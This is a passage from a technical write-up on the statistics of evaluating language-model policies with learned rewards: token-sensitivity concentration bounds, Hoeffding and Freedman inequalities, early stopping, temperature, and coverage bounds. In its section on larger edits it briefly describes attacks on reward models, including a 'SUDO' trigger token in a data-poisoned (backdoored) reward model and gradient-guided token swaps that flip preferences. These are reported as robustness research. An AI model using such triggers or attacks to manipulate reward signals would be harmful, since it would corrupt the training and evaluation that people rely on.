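Γ is the identity matrix plus powers of H, and H has no negative entries. Each entry of Γc is therefore at least as large as the matching entry of c, so ‖Γc‖² is at least ‖c‖². The token bound can tighten the guarantee only if ‖c‖ is below B. If replacing the token at a single position j can move the reward across its whole range, then cⱼ = B, so ‖c‖ is at least B and the token bound is no tighter.

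There is also a limit on how much the token bound can reduce the number of outputs needed. We can turn any output into any other one token at a time, so B is at most c₁ + … + c_T. If only s positions have nonzero sensitivity, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖c‖² ≥ B²/s, so the reduction is at most a factor of s. A twentyfold reduction therefore requires at least 20 positions with nonzero sensitivity.

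### A reward that depends only on the last token

Li's main application to language models is a reward that depends only on the last token, so that c = (0, …, 0, c_T). It comes with a condition on H: for every position, the direct influences of all the earlier tokens on that position must add up to at most some α below 1. In other words, every column of H sums to at most α. Under this condition, Li proves that

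P(|r(y) − g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²(1 − α)²/c_T²).

The proof uses the fact that Γc is the last column of Γ multiplied by c_T. The columns of Hˢ sum to at most αˢ, so each column of Γ sums to at most 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α). The sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum, so the proxy is at most c_T²/(1 − α)², which has no factor of the length T.

Li illustrates the result with a sliding-window process in which each token depends on the previous five and α is 0.8. As the text gets longer, ‖Γc‖² stays flat, while an older form of the bound grows in proportion to T. At 500 tokens, the older form gives a proxy of up to 12,500 c_T², and Li's formula gives 25 c_T². Li's formula is still loose, since the exact value of ‖Γc‖² is about 1.55 c_T² if each of the five previous tokens has an influence of 0.16.

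Hoeffding's proxy is c_T². Any two rewards differ by at most c_T, because only the last token counts, so the reward lies in an interval of that length. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to the reward as a single random number gives

P(|r(y) − g| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/c_T²)

for every policy, with no condition on H and no factor of (1 − α)². The 499 earlier tokens affect the distribution of the last one, but the lemma holds for any distribution on the interval. At α = 0.8, an evaluator who used Li's formula would need 25 times as many outputs for the same margin.

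Any reward with a fixed range already has a guarantee that doesn't depend on length, and the growth with T came from the older bounds for dependent sequences. Li therefore overstates the result by presenting it as a "rigorous mathematical justification for the stability of long-context reasoning".

The condition on H is also hard to meet. Sliding-window attention does not guarantee it, although Li argues that it does. Even if influence is zero outside the window, each entry inside can be as large as 1, so the window only bounds the sum by its length in tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a sum of 0.8 would require an average influence below 0.0002, where each influence is measured in the worst context for that pair of positions.

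Few learned rewards fit this case. A reward model produces its score at the final position, but earlier tokens can change that score because the network has read the whole output by then. A program that checks only the final answer comes closer to fitting. But if the answer is several tokens long and any of them can make it wrong, each has a sensitivity of B and Hoeffding's bound is again tighter.

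### A reward averaged over many tokens

The token bound does much better when the reward is spread evenly over the text. Suppose each of 500 tokens gets a score between 0 and 1 that depends only on that token, and the reward is the average. Every cⱼ is then 1/500, and so is ‖c‖². Suppose also that the rows of H, as well as its columns, sum to at most α. By a standard result called Schur's test, H then multiplies the length of a vector by at most α, so Γ multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − α). Hence

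‖Γc‖² ≤ 1/(T(1 − α)²).

At α = 0.8, the proxy is at most 0.05, compared with 1 for Hoeffding's inequality, so the evaluator needs 37 outputs for the prompt instead of 738 to estimate g to within 0.05 at 95% confidence.

The saving is at least a factor of T(1 − α)², which shrinks quickly as the dependence grows. With 500 tokens, this factor is 20 at α = 0.8, 5 at α = 0.9, and 1, the break-even point, at about α = 0.955. The break-even point rises with output length, reaching about α = 0.986 at 5,000 tokens.

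The improvement also depends on each score using only its own token. If each score also depends on the four tokens before it, replacing one token can change five scores. The sensitivities then rise to 5/500, ‖c‖² grows about 25-fold, and the limit on the proxy rises to about 1.2, which is worse than Hoeffding's. Averaging a network's scores at every position would usually give an even worse limit, because each score can depend on all the text so far.

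### A reward that any token can flip

Suppose a filter gives a reward of 0 if the output contains a certain banned token and 1 otherwise. Putting that token anywhere in a clean output changes the reward from 1 to 0, so cⱼ = 1 at every position. In general, if every token can move the reward across its whole range, ‖c‖² is TB², and ‖Γc‖² cannot be smaller. At 500 tokens, the token bound then requires at least 500 times as many outputs as Hoeffding's, even if all the tokens are independent. The sensitivity vector does not depend on how often a text occurs, so it is the same even if the policy writes the banned token only once in a million outputs.

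The next table gives the number of outputs needed to estimate g for one prompt to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, when T = 500 and B = 1. The first two rows assume α = 0.8.

| Reward | ‖c‖² | Token-level proxy | Outputs, token bound | Outputs, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the last token | 1 | at most 25 | 4,612 | 185 |
| Average of 500 token scores | 0.002 | at most 0.05 | 10 | 185 |
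| Any token can flip it | 500 | at least 500 | at least 92,222 | 185 |

### Outputs that can end early

The saving in the second row requires influences that add up to less than 1, but end-of-sequence tokens break this requirement. Once a policy draws an end token, padding fills the remaining positions. The next position therefore always holds padding after an end token and never after a text token. These two distributions have no overlap, so H(i, i+1) = 1 at every position where the policy can stop. This is true however unlikely the policy is to stop there, because H takes the maximum over all pairs of tokens.

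This violates Li's condition and also means the bound cannot be tighter than Hoeffding's. If neighbouring tokens always have influence 1, the route from k to j through every position in between contributes 1 to Γ(k, j). The first entry of Γc is then at least c₁ + … + c_T, which is at least B. So for a policy that can stop at any position, ‖Γc‖² is at least B² for any reward. For the average of 500 token scores, the proxy rises from 0.05 to at least 167.

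Forbidding the end token until position T would restore the saving, but the evaluator would then be measuring a different policy. Two remedies from the literature on dependent sequences don't help either:

- Paulin groups neighbouring tokens into blocks. For a Markov chain, suppose that the distributions following any two starting points come within a distance ε of each other after one block. With a suitable coupling, the matrix for the blocks then stretches vectors by a factor of at most (2 − ε)/(1 − ε), even if the influence between neighbouring tokens is 1. This works when influence is strong but fades. Padding continues to the last position, so the influence of stopping doesn't fade.
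- Chazottes and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on chains of unbounded memory, offer a second condition alongside the one on the sum of influences. For each j, it takes the largest distance between the next-token distributions after two histories that share their last j tokens, and it requires the product of one minus these distances to be positive. For j = 0 the histories share nothing, so one may have ended while the other continues. That distance is 1, and the product is zero.

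### Low temperature

Lowering the temperature makes a policy more predictable, so the variance of its rewards often falls. But the entries of H tend to rise. Near temperature zero, if replacing an earlier token changes the most likely next token, the next-token distributions before and after the replacement barely overlap.

The three-token policy from the previous section shows both effects. Each token after the first repeats the previous one with probability 0.75, and the reward is 1 if the last token is "good". We change the probability that the first token is "good" from 0.5 to 0.75. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.1.

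| Temperature | Probability of the likelier token | Influence between neighbours | ‖Γc‖² | True variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.05 | 0.184 |
| 0.25 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 2.86 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.99997 | 3.00 | 0.00005 |

The variance falls by a factor of about 5,000 while the token-level proxy more than doubles. For an output of T tokens, the proxy would approach T. If p is the probability of the more likely token, the variance here is exactly p(1 − p)‖Γc‖². The token bound replaces p(1 − p) with its largest possible value, 1/4, which is reasonable when p is near 1/2 but far too large when p is near 1.

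Part of the problem is that the bound is sub-Gaussian. At temperature 0.1, the smallest variance proxy that any sub-Gaussian bound could use for this reward is about 0.20, which is a fifth of Hoeffding's but still far larger than the variance. To benefit fully from a policy that rarely departs from its usual output, a bound has to use the variance itself, as Bernstein's does.

Real models show the same strong influence between tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models at temperature 0 in two 16-bit number formats, which round slightly differently. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats. Typically, two candidate tokens were almost tied, rounding reversed their order, and the rest of the text diverged. On 100 mathematics problems, a model with 1.1 billion parameters gave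 different outputs for 59, and 24 of those pairs also differed in length.

The reward often stays the same despite such changes. On a set of programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote identical text in both formats 26.2% of the time, but the programs had the same test result 97.6% of the time. The token bound can't reflect this because it combines the largest influence with the largest sensitivity, even if the two never occur in the same text.

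These experiments also show that the variance is not always zero at temperature 0, which removes the randomness of sampling but not the effects of rounding. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered one prompt alone and then in four different batches. Three batches reproduced the original output, but in a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the output differed from the 58th token onwards.

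### Noise from the choice of prompts

Even when the token bound is tighter, it does not cover the error from the choice of prompts, because its proof treats the prompt as fixed.

Suppose g varies over an interval of length B_g across the population of prompts. The moment generating functions for the two parts of the error multiply, so the average score for one prompt has a variance proxy of V/K + B_g² around J. In the running example, the evaluator knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so B_g could be 1. With the favourable V = 0.05 and K = 1, the combined proxy is 1.05, which is larger than the 1 that Hoeffding's bound gives directly. The margin for the population therefore stays at 0.043.

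The token bound helps if the evaluator cares only about the 1,000 prompts in the sample. With V = 0.05 and one output per prompt, the margin is 0.0096 instead of Hoeffding's 0.043.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds to Wang's evidence that within-prompt noise matters more for comparisons than for single averages. It splits the variance in the utility of several models' responses into differences between prompts (44%), each model's strengths and weaknesses on specific prompts (24%), variation between repeated draws (25%), and average differences between models (the rest). For a single model, the first two both count as variation between prompts, so repeated draws make up 27% of the variance. Eliminating that part would shrink the standard error by only about 15%. When two models answer the same prompts, the differences between prompts cancel, and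 repeated draws make up about half of the remaining variance.

### Replacing the worst case with an average

A natural way to improve the token bound is to weigh each text by how often the policy produces it. Chazottes and colleagues did part of this in their earlier paper on random fields. At each point in an actual output, they consider the two next tokens whose continuations differ most, and record the probability that the coupled continuations differ at each later position. These probabilities form a matrix D, which varies from one output to another. They then average the square of each entry over the outputs that the process really produces, and take the square root. With 𝒟 for the resulting matrix, they prove that

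Var(r(y)) ≤ ‖𝒟c‖².

The proof uses the same martingale as the token bound. The changes Δₖ are uncorrelated, so the variance of the reward is the sum of their mean squares. For each output, |Δₖ| is at most the kth entry of Dc. We can also divide the bound by 4, because each Δₖ has mean zero and lies in an interval whose length is that entry, so its variance is at most a quarter of the entry squared.

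A bound on the variance is weaker than an exponential bound. Chazottes and colleagues had to use the weaker bound because one of their applications, a model of a magnet at low temperature, does not satisfy an exponential one. An evaluator working with a learned reward loses little by this, because the reward has a known range. The evaluator can put the variance bound into Bernstein's inequality and recover an exponential guarantee for an average of K outputs.

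The larger drawback is that the improved bound averages only over the text so far. For the next token, it still uses the two worst values, and the end token is always among the candidates. In the three-token example at temperature 0.1, the bound gives a variance of 0.75, while the true variance is 0.00005.

Averaging over the next token as well would solve this. If we draw two candidates for token k independently from the policy, the variance of Δₖ is half the mean squared gap between the expected final rewards after each. At low temperature the two candidates are nearly always the same token, so the variance goes to zero, as it should. But these gaps are hard to compute. Chazottes and colleagues remark that using the coupling more finely could give better results, but requires knowing much more about it than one usually does.

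A newer result keeps the exponential form. A sampler can draw each token with one random number, so a whole output is a function of T independent random numbers. Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi (2026), in *Finitary coding and Gaussian concentration for random fields*, use an inequality of Talagrand and Marton for such functions. The inequality allows the sensitivity to each random number to depend on the values of all of them, and its variance proxy is four times the sum of the mean squared sensitivities. Chazottes et al. apply it to stationary processes in which each symbol depends on the random numbers within a random radius R of it. The variance proxy is then 16‖c‖² times the average of (2R + 1)². For the average of 500 token scores, this bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only if the average of (2R + 1)² is below about 31, which means a radius of about two tokens, far shorter than a language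 model's memory.

### Using the variance of each step

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, is the martingale version of Bernstein's. Let v be a limit on the sum of the conditional variances of the changes Δₖ, each computed from the text so far, and let m be a limit on the size of any one change. In the form given by *Safe and adaptive importance sampling* (2019), the inequality bounds the probability of a total deviation of t or more by

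2 exp(−t²/(2(v + mt/3))).

*Gaussian martingale inequality applies to random functions and maxima of empirical processes* (2017) points out that this inequality is sharper for moderate deviations than the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality behind the token bound. However, its tail is not Gaussian in general.

The conditional variances could be far below their worst case, because language models are nearly certain of many of their tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when the model is certain. The sample was over a million tokens from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B at temperature 1, on problems from a mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. At these positions, the top token has a probability of at least 0.9986, so the variance of Δₖ is less than 1/150 of the maximum for an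 interval of the same length.

Only 20% of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672, but a token just below that level can still be nearly as uncertain as a coin flip. If every Δₖ had an interval of the same length, these figures would guarantee only that v is about half its worst-case value. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, which would bring v down to about 40% of that value. Any larger reduction would require knowing how much each uncertain token affects the expected reward.

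The conditional variances sum, on average, to the variance of the reward, so v cannot be smaller than that variance. A perfect token-by-token analysis would therefore give a Bernstein bound with the true within-prompt variance, which the evaluator can estimate without looking at the tokens.

### Estimating the variance from the scores

With two outputs for a prompt, half the squared difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of the within-prompt variance. Suppose an evaluator does this for a fixed benchmark of 1,000 prompts, and the estimates average 0.01. Each estimate lies between 0 and 0.5, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true average variance is at most 0.0315, except with probability 0.025. Bernstein's inequality with that variance, and the other 0.025 of the failure probability, gives a margin of 0.012 for the average over the benchmark. Hoeffding's margin for the same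 2,000 outputs is 0.030. The calculation uses neither c nor H, and it is valid for outputs that end early and at any temperature. (For a population of prompts, the empirical Bernstein bound on the prompt averages does the same job.)

The evaluator could also use a first round of outputs to decide which prompts need more. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) studies a two-stage design that chooses the number of further outputs for each prompt based on the spread of its pilot scores. It cites a warning from earlier work that allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than equal allocation. If a policy solves a problem half the time, two pilot outputs will both succeed or both fail half the time. When that happens, the estimated spread is zero, even though the prompt is one of those that most need repeating.

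With only one output per prompt, an evaluator can measure the total spread of the scores but not how much of it lies within prompts. The total is a valid upper limit on the within-prompt spread, and a token bound could lower that limit on a fixed benchmark. The token bound requires values of c and H that hold for every possible text, and a policy that cannot stop early.

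## How much single tokens matter in real models

The token bound depends on c and H, which contain the largest effects that one token can have on the reward and on later tokens. An experimenter can measure a token's effect in two ways. The first is to change token j in a finished output, keep the other tokens fixed and score the text again. The size of the change in score is a lower bound on cⱼ. The second is to cut the output off after token k, replace that token, sample new continuations from the policy and average their scores. The difference between this average and the average for the original token estimates the change in expected reward, including the effect of the new token on what the policy writes later. The martingale proof needs an upper bound dₖ on the size of this change.

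The two measurements can differ widely. Changing an 8 to a 10 halfway through a finished solution leaves the final answer correct, and the score may barely move. But a policy that continues from the 10 may well reach a wrong answer.

### What a finite number of edits can show

Because cⱼ is a maximum over all possible outputs, tests give only a lower limit on it, as with H. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every substitute at every position of one 500-token output means scoring about 25 million variants. Testing edits can therefore show that the token bound is large, but not that it is small. If the measured sensitivities already give a ‖c‖ of at least B, the token bound is no tighter than Hoeffding's, and further tests cannot change that.

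Edits to many tokens at once give a much weaker lower bound on ‖c‖². If replacing s tokens moves the reward by D, the sensitivities at those positions sum to at least D, so their squares sum to at least D²/s. A paraphrase that changes 100 tokens and moves the reward by 0.5 therefore shows only that ‖c‖² is at least 0.0025. Deleting one word also counts as a large edit, because it moves every later token to a new position.

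### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) restricted outputs to a single token so that they could search them exhaustively. With each of ten open-source reward models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, they scored every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones.

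One 3-billion-parameter model gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom" and its lowest, −11.43, to ".assertFalse", a fragment of program code. The difference of 14.8 is the exact sensitivity for one-token answers to this prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference means odds of more than two million to one in favour of "freedom".

The standard deviation across tokens was only 1.6, so the variance was about a twentieth of what Hoeffding's bound allows for this range. Most tokens scored low and a few scored very high, so a random sample can easily miss the maximum. About 84% of random samples of 1,000 substitutes would contain none of the 22 highest-scoring tokens.

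A raw sensitivity means little by itself, because the models use very different scales. The variance across tokens ranged from less than 0.001 to 12. Dividing a reward by ten divides both c and B by ten, so only their ratio matters.

Christian and colleagues extended the search to longer outputs with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses the network's gradients to find promising token swaps. A guided search usually gets closer to the maximum than random edits do, but it still gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

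### Larger edits

Most robustness tests of reward models change more than one token. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs of good and bad responses and checked whether ten leading reward models still ranked the good one higher. The transformations included paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. The smallest edit deleted one word from the prompt and one from the response. In the mathematics data, the good answers originally all used one format and the bad answers another. Swapping the formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case.

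An edit can change a reward model's scores a lot without changing its ranking accuracy, because shifting both responses' scores by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses three methods to search for edits that reverse a preference. The first finds the tokens where the reward has the largest gradient, has GPT-4o reword the text at those positions, and repeats until the preference flips. The second appends a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. The third adds the token "SUDO" to the prompt of a reward model whose training data an attacker has poisoned. The third method tests a single token, but it doesn't measure c, because c describes edits to the output with the prompt held fixed.

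*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model's confidence in the better response falls significantly under ten kinds of perturbation. The test uses the average fall over a dataset. If one edit in a thousand lowers the confidence by 0.5 and the others have no effect, the average fall is only 0.0005, while the worst case is 0.5.

| Source | Edit | Quantity measured |
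|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | One token, as the whole answer | Exact sensitivity for one-token outputs |
| Wu and colleagues | From one deleted word to a full paraphrase | Ranking accuracy |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Rewording, or an added phrase | Reversed preferences |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | One trigger token in the prompt | Reversed preferences in a poisoned model |
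| Zang and colleagues | Ten kinds of larger perturbation | Average loss of confidence |

### Changing a token and letting the policy continue

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured the combined effect of a token and the text that follows it. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer to each of 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

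A statistical test was then used to find points where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly. It detected at least one in 63% of the answers on a letter-manipulation task, 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and none on a coin-flip task. On a question about an actress, the distribution was stable until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" (for Mia Sara) instead of "Robin" (for Robin Tunney, the correct answer). From then on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name. Some abrupt changes occurred at less obvious tokens, such as an opening parenthesis.

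Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that the model would complete an answer without drawing a token that shifts the distribution of final answers by more than 0.6 in Euclidean distance. This probability averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. The printed formula would make it rise over the course of the answer, but the plotted curves fall, so they presumably come from the standard survival formula. A Euclidean distance of 0.6 means a total variation distance of at least 0.42, which the noise in 30 continuations would rarely produce.

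Sampling noise explains many of the smaller movements in the distribution of answers. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, sampling 200 continuations for each candidate token, or 1,000 on two of the questions. The fluctuations shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations. With enough samples, the distribution stayed nearly constant or drifted slowly along most of the text and changed sharply at a few forks. Their analysis of larger forks covers 35 questions with a jump of more than 0.15 in total variation distance and 21 with a jump of more than 0.20.

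This noise inflates estimates of the variance that each token contributes. Suppose the expected reward stays at 0.5 for 400 positions, and an evaluator estimates it at each position from 30 continuations scored right or wrong. The squared changes between neighbouring estimates will add up to about 6.7 from noise alone, although the variance of a reward between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Even with 200 continuations per position, they will add up to about 1.0. The evaluator can remove this bias by splitting the continuations at each position into two halves, estimating each change once from each half, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one.

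Next-token entropy takes much less compute than resampling, but it is a poor substitute. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that high entropy often marks a choice between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) selects forks by the model's confidence and reports that, on one set of competition problems, 83% of them came within or just after a key reasoning step. This shows where the model is uncertain, but not how much the choice changes the answer.

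Both forking studies leave out tokens with a probability below 5%, so they don't measure the worst case that dₖ must cover. They are more informative about the conditional variances in Freedman's inequality. If the reward depends only on the final answer, Δₖ is at most the change in the answer distribution at token k, so it is close to zero along the stretches where that distribution barely changes.

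### Scores for unfinished outputs

Resampling would be unnecessary if the reward model could estimate the expected final reward from an unfinished output, but ordinary training doesn't produce such estimates. When *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compared the scores of two responses at their midpoints, a standard reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 51.1% of the time, barely above chance.

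The paper's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. One is the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between each token's score and the next token's score. In both, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. Outputs that share their first k tokens can end with different scores, and the prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean of those final scores. The ideal score after k tokens is therefore the expected final reward, Mₖ. This training raised midpoint accuracy to 84.7% and barely changed accuracy on complete responses (92.5%, against 92.6% before).

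If the scores equalled Mₖ exactly, their changes from token to token would be the martingale differences Δₖ, whose mean squares add up to the variance of the reward. An evaluator could then sample many outputs for a prompt and average the squared change at each position to estimate how much of the variance arises there. In the three-token policy from earlier, where each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.75 and the reward depends only on the last token, the three averages are 0.016, 0.047 and 0.188, so the last token contributes three-quarters of the total variance of 0.25.

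The trained scores only approximate this. If a true martingale's changes are about equally large throughout an output of T tokens, the average squared distance to the final score is about T/2 times the average squared change per token. For the Llama model these averages are 1.22 and 0.06, which would fit outputs of about 40 tokens. Preference data usually contain much longer responses, so much of the movement is probably noise that later cancels out. In the paper's tests, the prediction error is also correlated with the current score, which couldn't happen if the scores were exact expectations. The score often jumps at the end token because until then the response could still add a mistake or a correction.

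The scores also predict how the training responses would continue, and the policy under evaluation may continue differently. An exact split by position would show which parts of an output make the reward uncertain, but even that would not narrow the evaluator's interval.

### Designs that limit sensitivity

A learned reward can be too insensitive to a single token. Suppose the target reward differs by D between two outputs that differ only in token j. A learned reward with sensitivity cⱼ must be wrong by at least (D − cⱼ)/2 on one of them. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had a 10 in place of an 8, the temporally coherent model's score fell sharply at that token, as it should. If careful raters give the correct list 1 and the faulty list 0, a reward with a sensitivity of 0.045 would be wrong by almost 0.48 on at least one of the lists.

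**Sums of token scores** keep c small only if each score depends on few tokens. If each score depends on w tokens (five in the earlier example), ‖c‖² is at most w²/T. For 500 independent tokens, this limit is below Hoeffding's proxy if w is at most 22. With the earlier dependence of α = 0.8, w can be at most 4, which is too few tokens to evaluate an argument.

ImplicitPRM, a baseline in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, also computes its reward as a sum over tokens. Each term is the log of the ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to the next token. But each probability depends on all the preceding text, so changing one token can change every later term, and the sum gives no useful bound on c. On complete responses, ImplicitPRM was 6 to 11 points less accurate than standard reward models, though differences in training may explain part of the gap.

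**Smoothness penalties** reduce average changes rather than the largest one. The penalty on neighbouring scores compares successive prefixes of the same text, while cⱼ compares two different texts. After an edit, the gap between the two texts' scores can grow in small steps over hundreds of tokens. Wu and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On chat data, this reduced the loss of accuracy under their transformations from 15.3 to 7.9 points.

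*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) instead gives less weight to training pairs whose score difference changes a lot when only the style of the better response is edited. The next table shows how each method changed accuracy on unaltered data. Rows from different sources use different test sets.

| Method | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on neighbouring scores, weight 0.1 | 92.6% | 92.4% |
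| Penalty on neighbouring scores, weight 10 | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| Penalty on distance to the final score, weight 0.01 | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Penalty on distance to the final score, weight 1 | 92.6% | 72.8% |
| Paraphrase penalty (Wu and colleagues), chat | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Paraphrase penalty (Wu and colleagues), safety | 84.6% | 78.9% |
| Reweighting (Liu and colleagues), 4-billion-parameter model | 69.0% | 73.1% |

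Mild penalties barely reduce accuracy, but strong ones reduce it a lot. The last row suggests that reducing sensitivity can improve accuracy when the model was reacting to irrelevant stylistic features. None of these methods guarantees a small c.

A Lipschitz limit would guarantee a bound on ‖c‖. It caps how fast the score can change with the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. If the cap is L and no two token embeddings are more than R apart, then cⱼ is at most LR for every possible text. Keeping ‖c‖ below B this way requires LR to be below B/√T, which is 4.5% of the range for 500 tokens. The reward would then be wrong, as it was on the Fibonacci list, whenever a single token decides whether an answer is right.

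*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) uses a related condition in its theory of text search. It assumes that two candidate tokens lead to similar final values if they lead to similar next-token distributions. The constant in this condition can grow in proportion to the remaining length, so for a long output the condition would barely constrain a reward between 0 and 1.

### How large ‖Γc‖ is likely to be

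The one-word experiment also gives a lower bound on ‖c‖² for long outputs. If a policy can stop early, a one-word answer is a 500-token output with an end token and padding after the first word. The outputs "freedom" and ".assertFalse" then differ only in position 1. The logistic function σ maps their scores to 0.966 and almost exactly 0, so c₁ is at least 0.966 and ‖c‖² is at least 0.93. Hoeffding's proxy is 1, so one other position with a sensitivity of 0.26 would make the token bound the looser of the two.

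Each fork gives a lower bound on an entry of Γc, because the kth entry is at least as large as any gap in expected reward between two choices of token k. A fork that changes the probability of a correct answer by 0.42 contributes at least 0.42² ≈ 0.18 to ‖Γc‖². Such forks at six different positions bring the total above 1, and they can come from different outputs to the same prompt.

The best case for the token bound is a policy that cannot stop early and a reward that averages 500 separate token scores. In this case c is tiny, but H is not. After "Mia" in the actress example, the next word is almost certainly "Sara", and after "Robin" it is almost certainly "Tunney", so the two next-token distributions hardly overlap. Rare words that span two tokens have the same effect and can begin at almost any position. If the direct influence between neighbouring tokens is 0.99 throughout, Γ(k, j) is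 at least 0.99^(j−k), and ‖Γc‖² is at least 14. Even in this best case, the token bound would then require at least 14 times as many outputs as Hoeffding's.

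## From the learned reward to the reward it stands for

Larger samples, better intervals and token sensitivities all concern the sampling error, |Ĵ − J|. An evaluator who makes that error very small knows the policy's average learned reward, J, but may still know almost nothing about its average target reward, J⋆.

### What the scores leave open

Suppose a policy's outputs look nothing like those used to train the reward model, and two groups of careful raters, A and B, agree with the learned reward on every output in the training data. On the policy's outputs, group A still agrees with it, but group B gives every output 0. Both groups would have made the same choices in the training comparisons, so the reward model and the policy's scores would be the same whichever group had made them. If 1,000 scores average 0.70, J⋆ is probably within 0.043 of 0.70 for group A but exactly 0 for group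 B.

Any interval for J⋆ computed from the scores alone must contain both values, however many scores are collected. If the policy produces outputs outside the training data only with probability q, the two values can still differ by up to q. A bound on |J − J⋆| therefore needs some link between the policy's outputs and the outputs that people judged.

### What comparisons determine

Even where people did judge responses, their comparisons determine the raw scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns developers not to read a raw score as an absolute utility. The difference between two policies' average scores on the same prompts does not have this problem, because each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels.

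The cancellation works only for raw scores. In the earlier example, one policy scored 0 and 4 equally often and another always scored 1.8. Applying the logistic function σ to each score gave averages of 0.74 and 0.86. Subtracting 4 from every score for that prompt, which no comparison could detect, changes these averages to 0.26 and 0.10 and reverses the ranking of the two policies.

An evaluator can avoid this by fixing a reference output y₀ for each prompt and scoring every output y by σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y₀)), the predicted probability that y beats y₀. The constant cancels in the difference, and the score lies between 0 and 1, so all the sampling bounds apply. The average is then a predicted win rate, which comparisons can determine.

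Preference data determine the relative rewards of two outputs only if comparisons connect them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs that people compare, provided some set of scores fits those probabilities. Suppose raters compared short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. Adding 3 to the score of every long answer would fit the data equally well, so the data could not show whether a policy that writes long answers is better than one that writes short ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) also notes that learned utilities are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

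Sometimes no set of scores fits people's choices. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score difference is 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, the model is wrong for these three outputs. Training still returns scores, and Pukdee and colleagues show that they are the best compromise weighted by how often each pair occurs. A developer who collected more comparisons of A with C would therefore learn a different reward from the same people. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when raters attend unevenly, the compromise can reverse the ranking they would give after careful thought. Even a perfect fit does not guarantee that the learned reward matches the target reward. A habitual preference for familiar formats can fit the model, though it is not part of the considered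 judgement that the target reward stands for.

### The coverage bound

Tang and colleagues bound the reward-model error by comparing the policy's outputs with the training outputs. Let P be the distribution of prompts and outputs on which the developer trained the reward model, and Q the distribution that the evaluator samples. Write e = r − r⋆ for the error on a single output, and w for the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P. Then

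J − J⋆ = E_Q[e] = E_P[w · e],

because weighting the training outputs by w turns their average into the policy's average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √E_P[w²] · √E_P[e²] in size. The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution; call it L. For the first, the χ² divergence is defined as E_P[(w − 1)²]. Since w averages 1 under P, this equals E_P[w²] − 1. So

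|J − J⋆| ≤ C · L, where C = √(1 + χ²).

C is the coverage coefficient. It is 1 when the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the training outputs, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. With L = 0.1 and C = 2, the bound on the error is 0.2. Adding the sampling margin from the running example gives a total of 0.243, so for an average score of 0.70, J⋆ is between 0.457 and 0.943.

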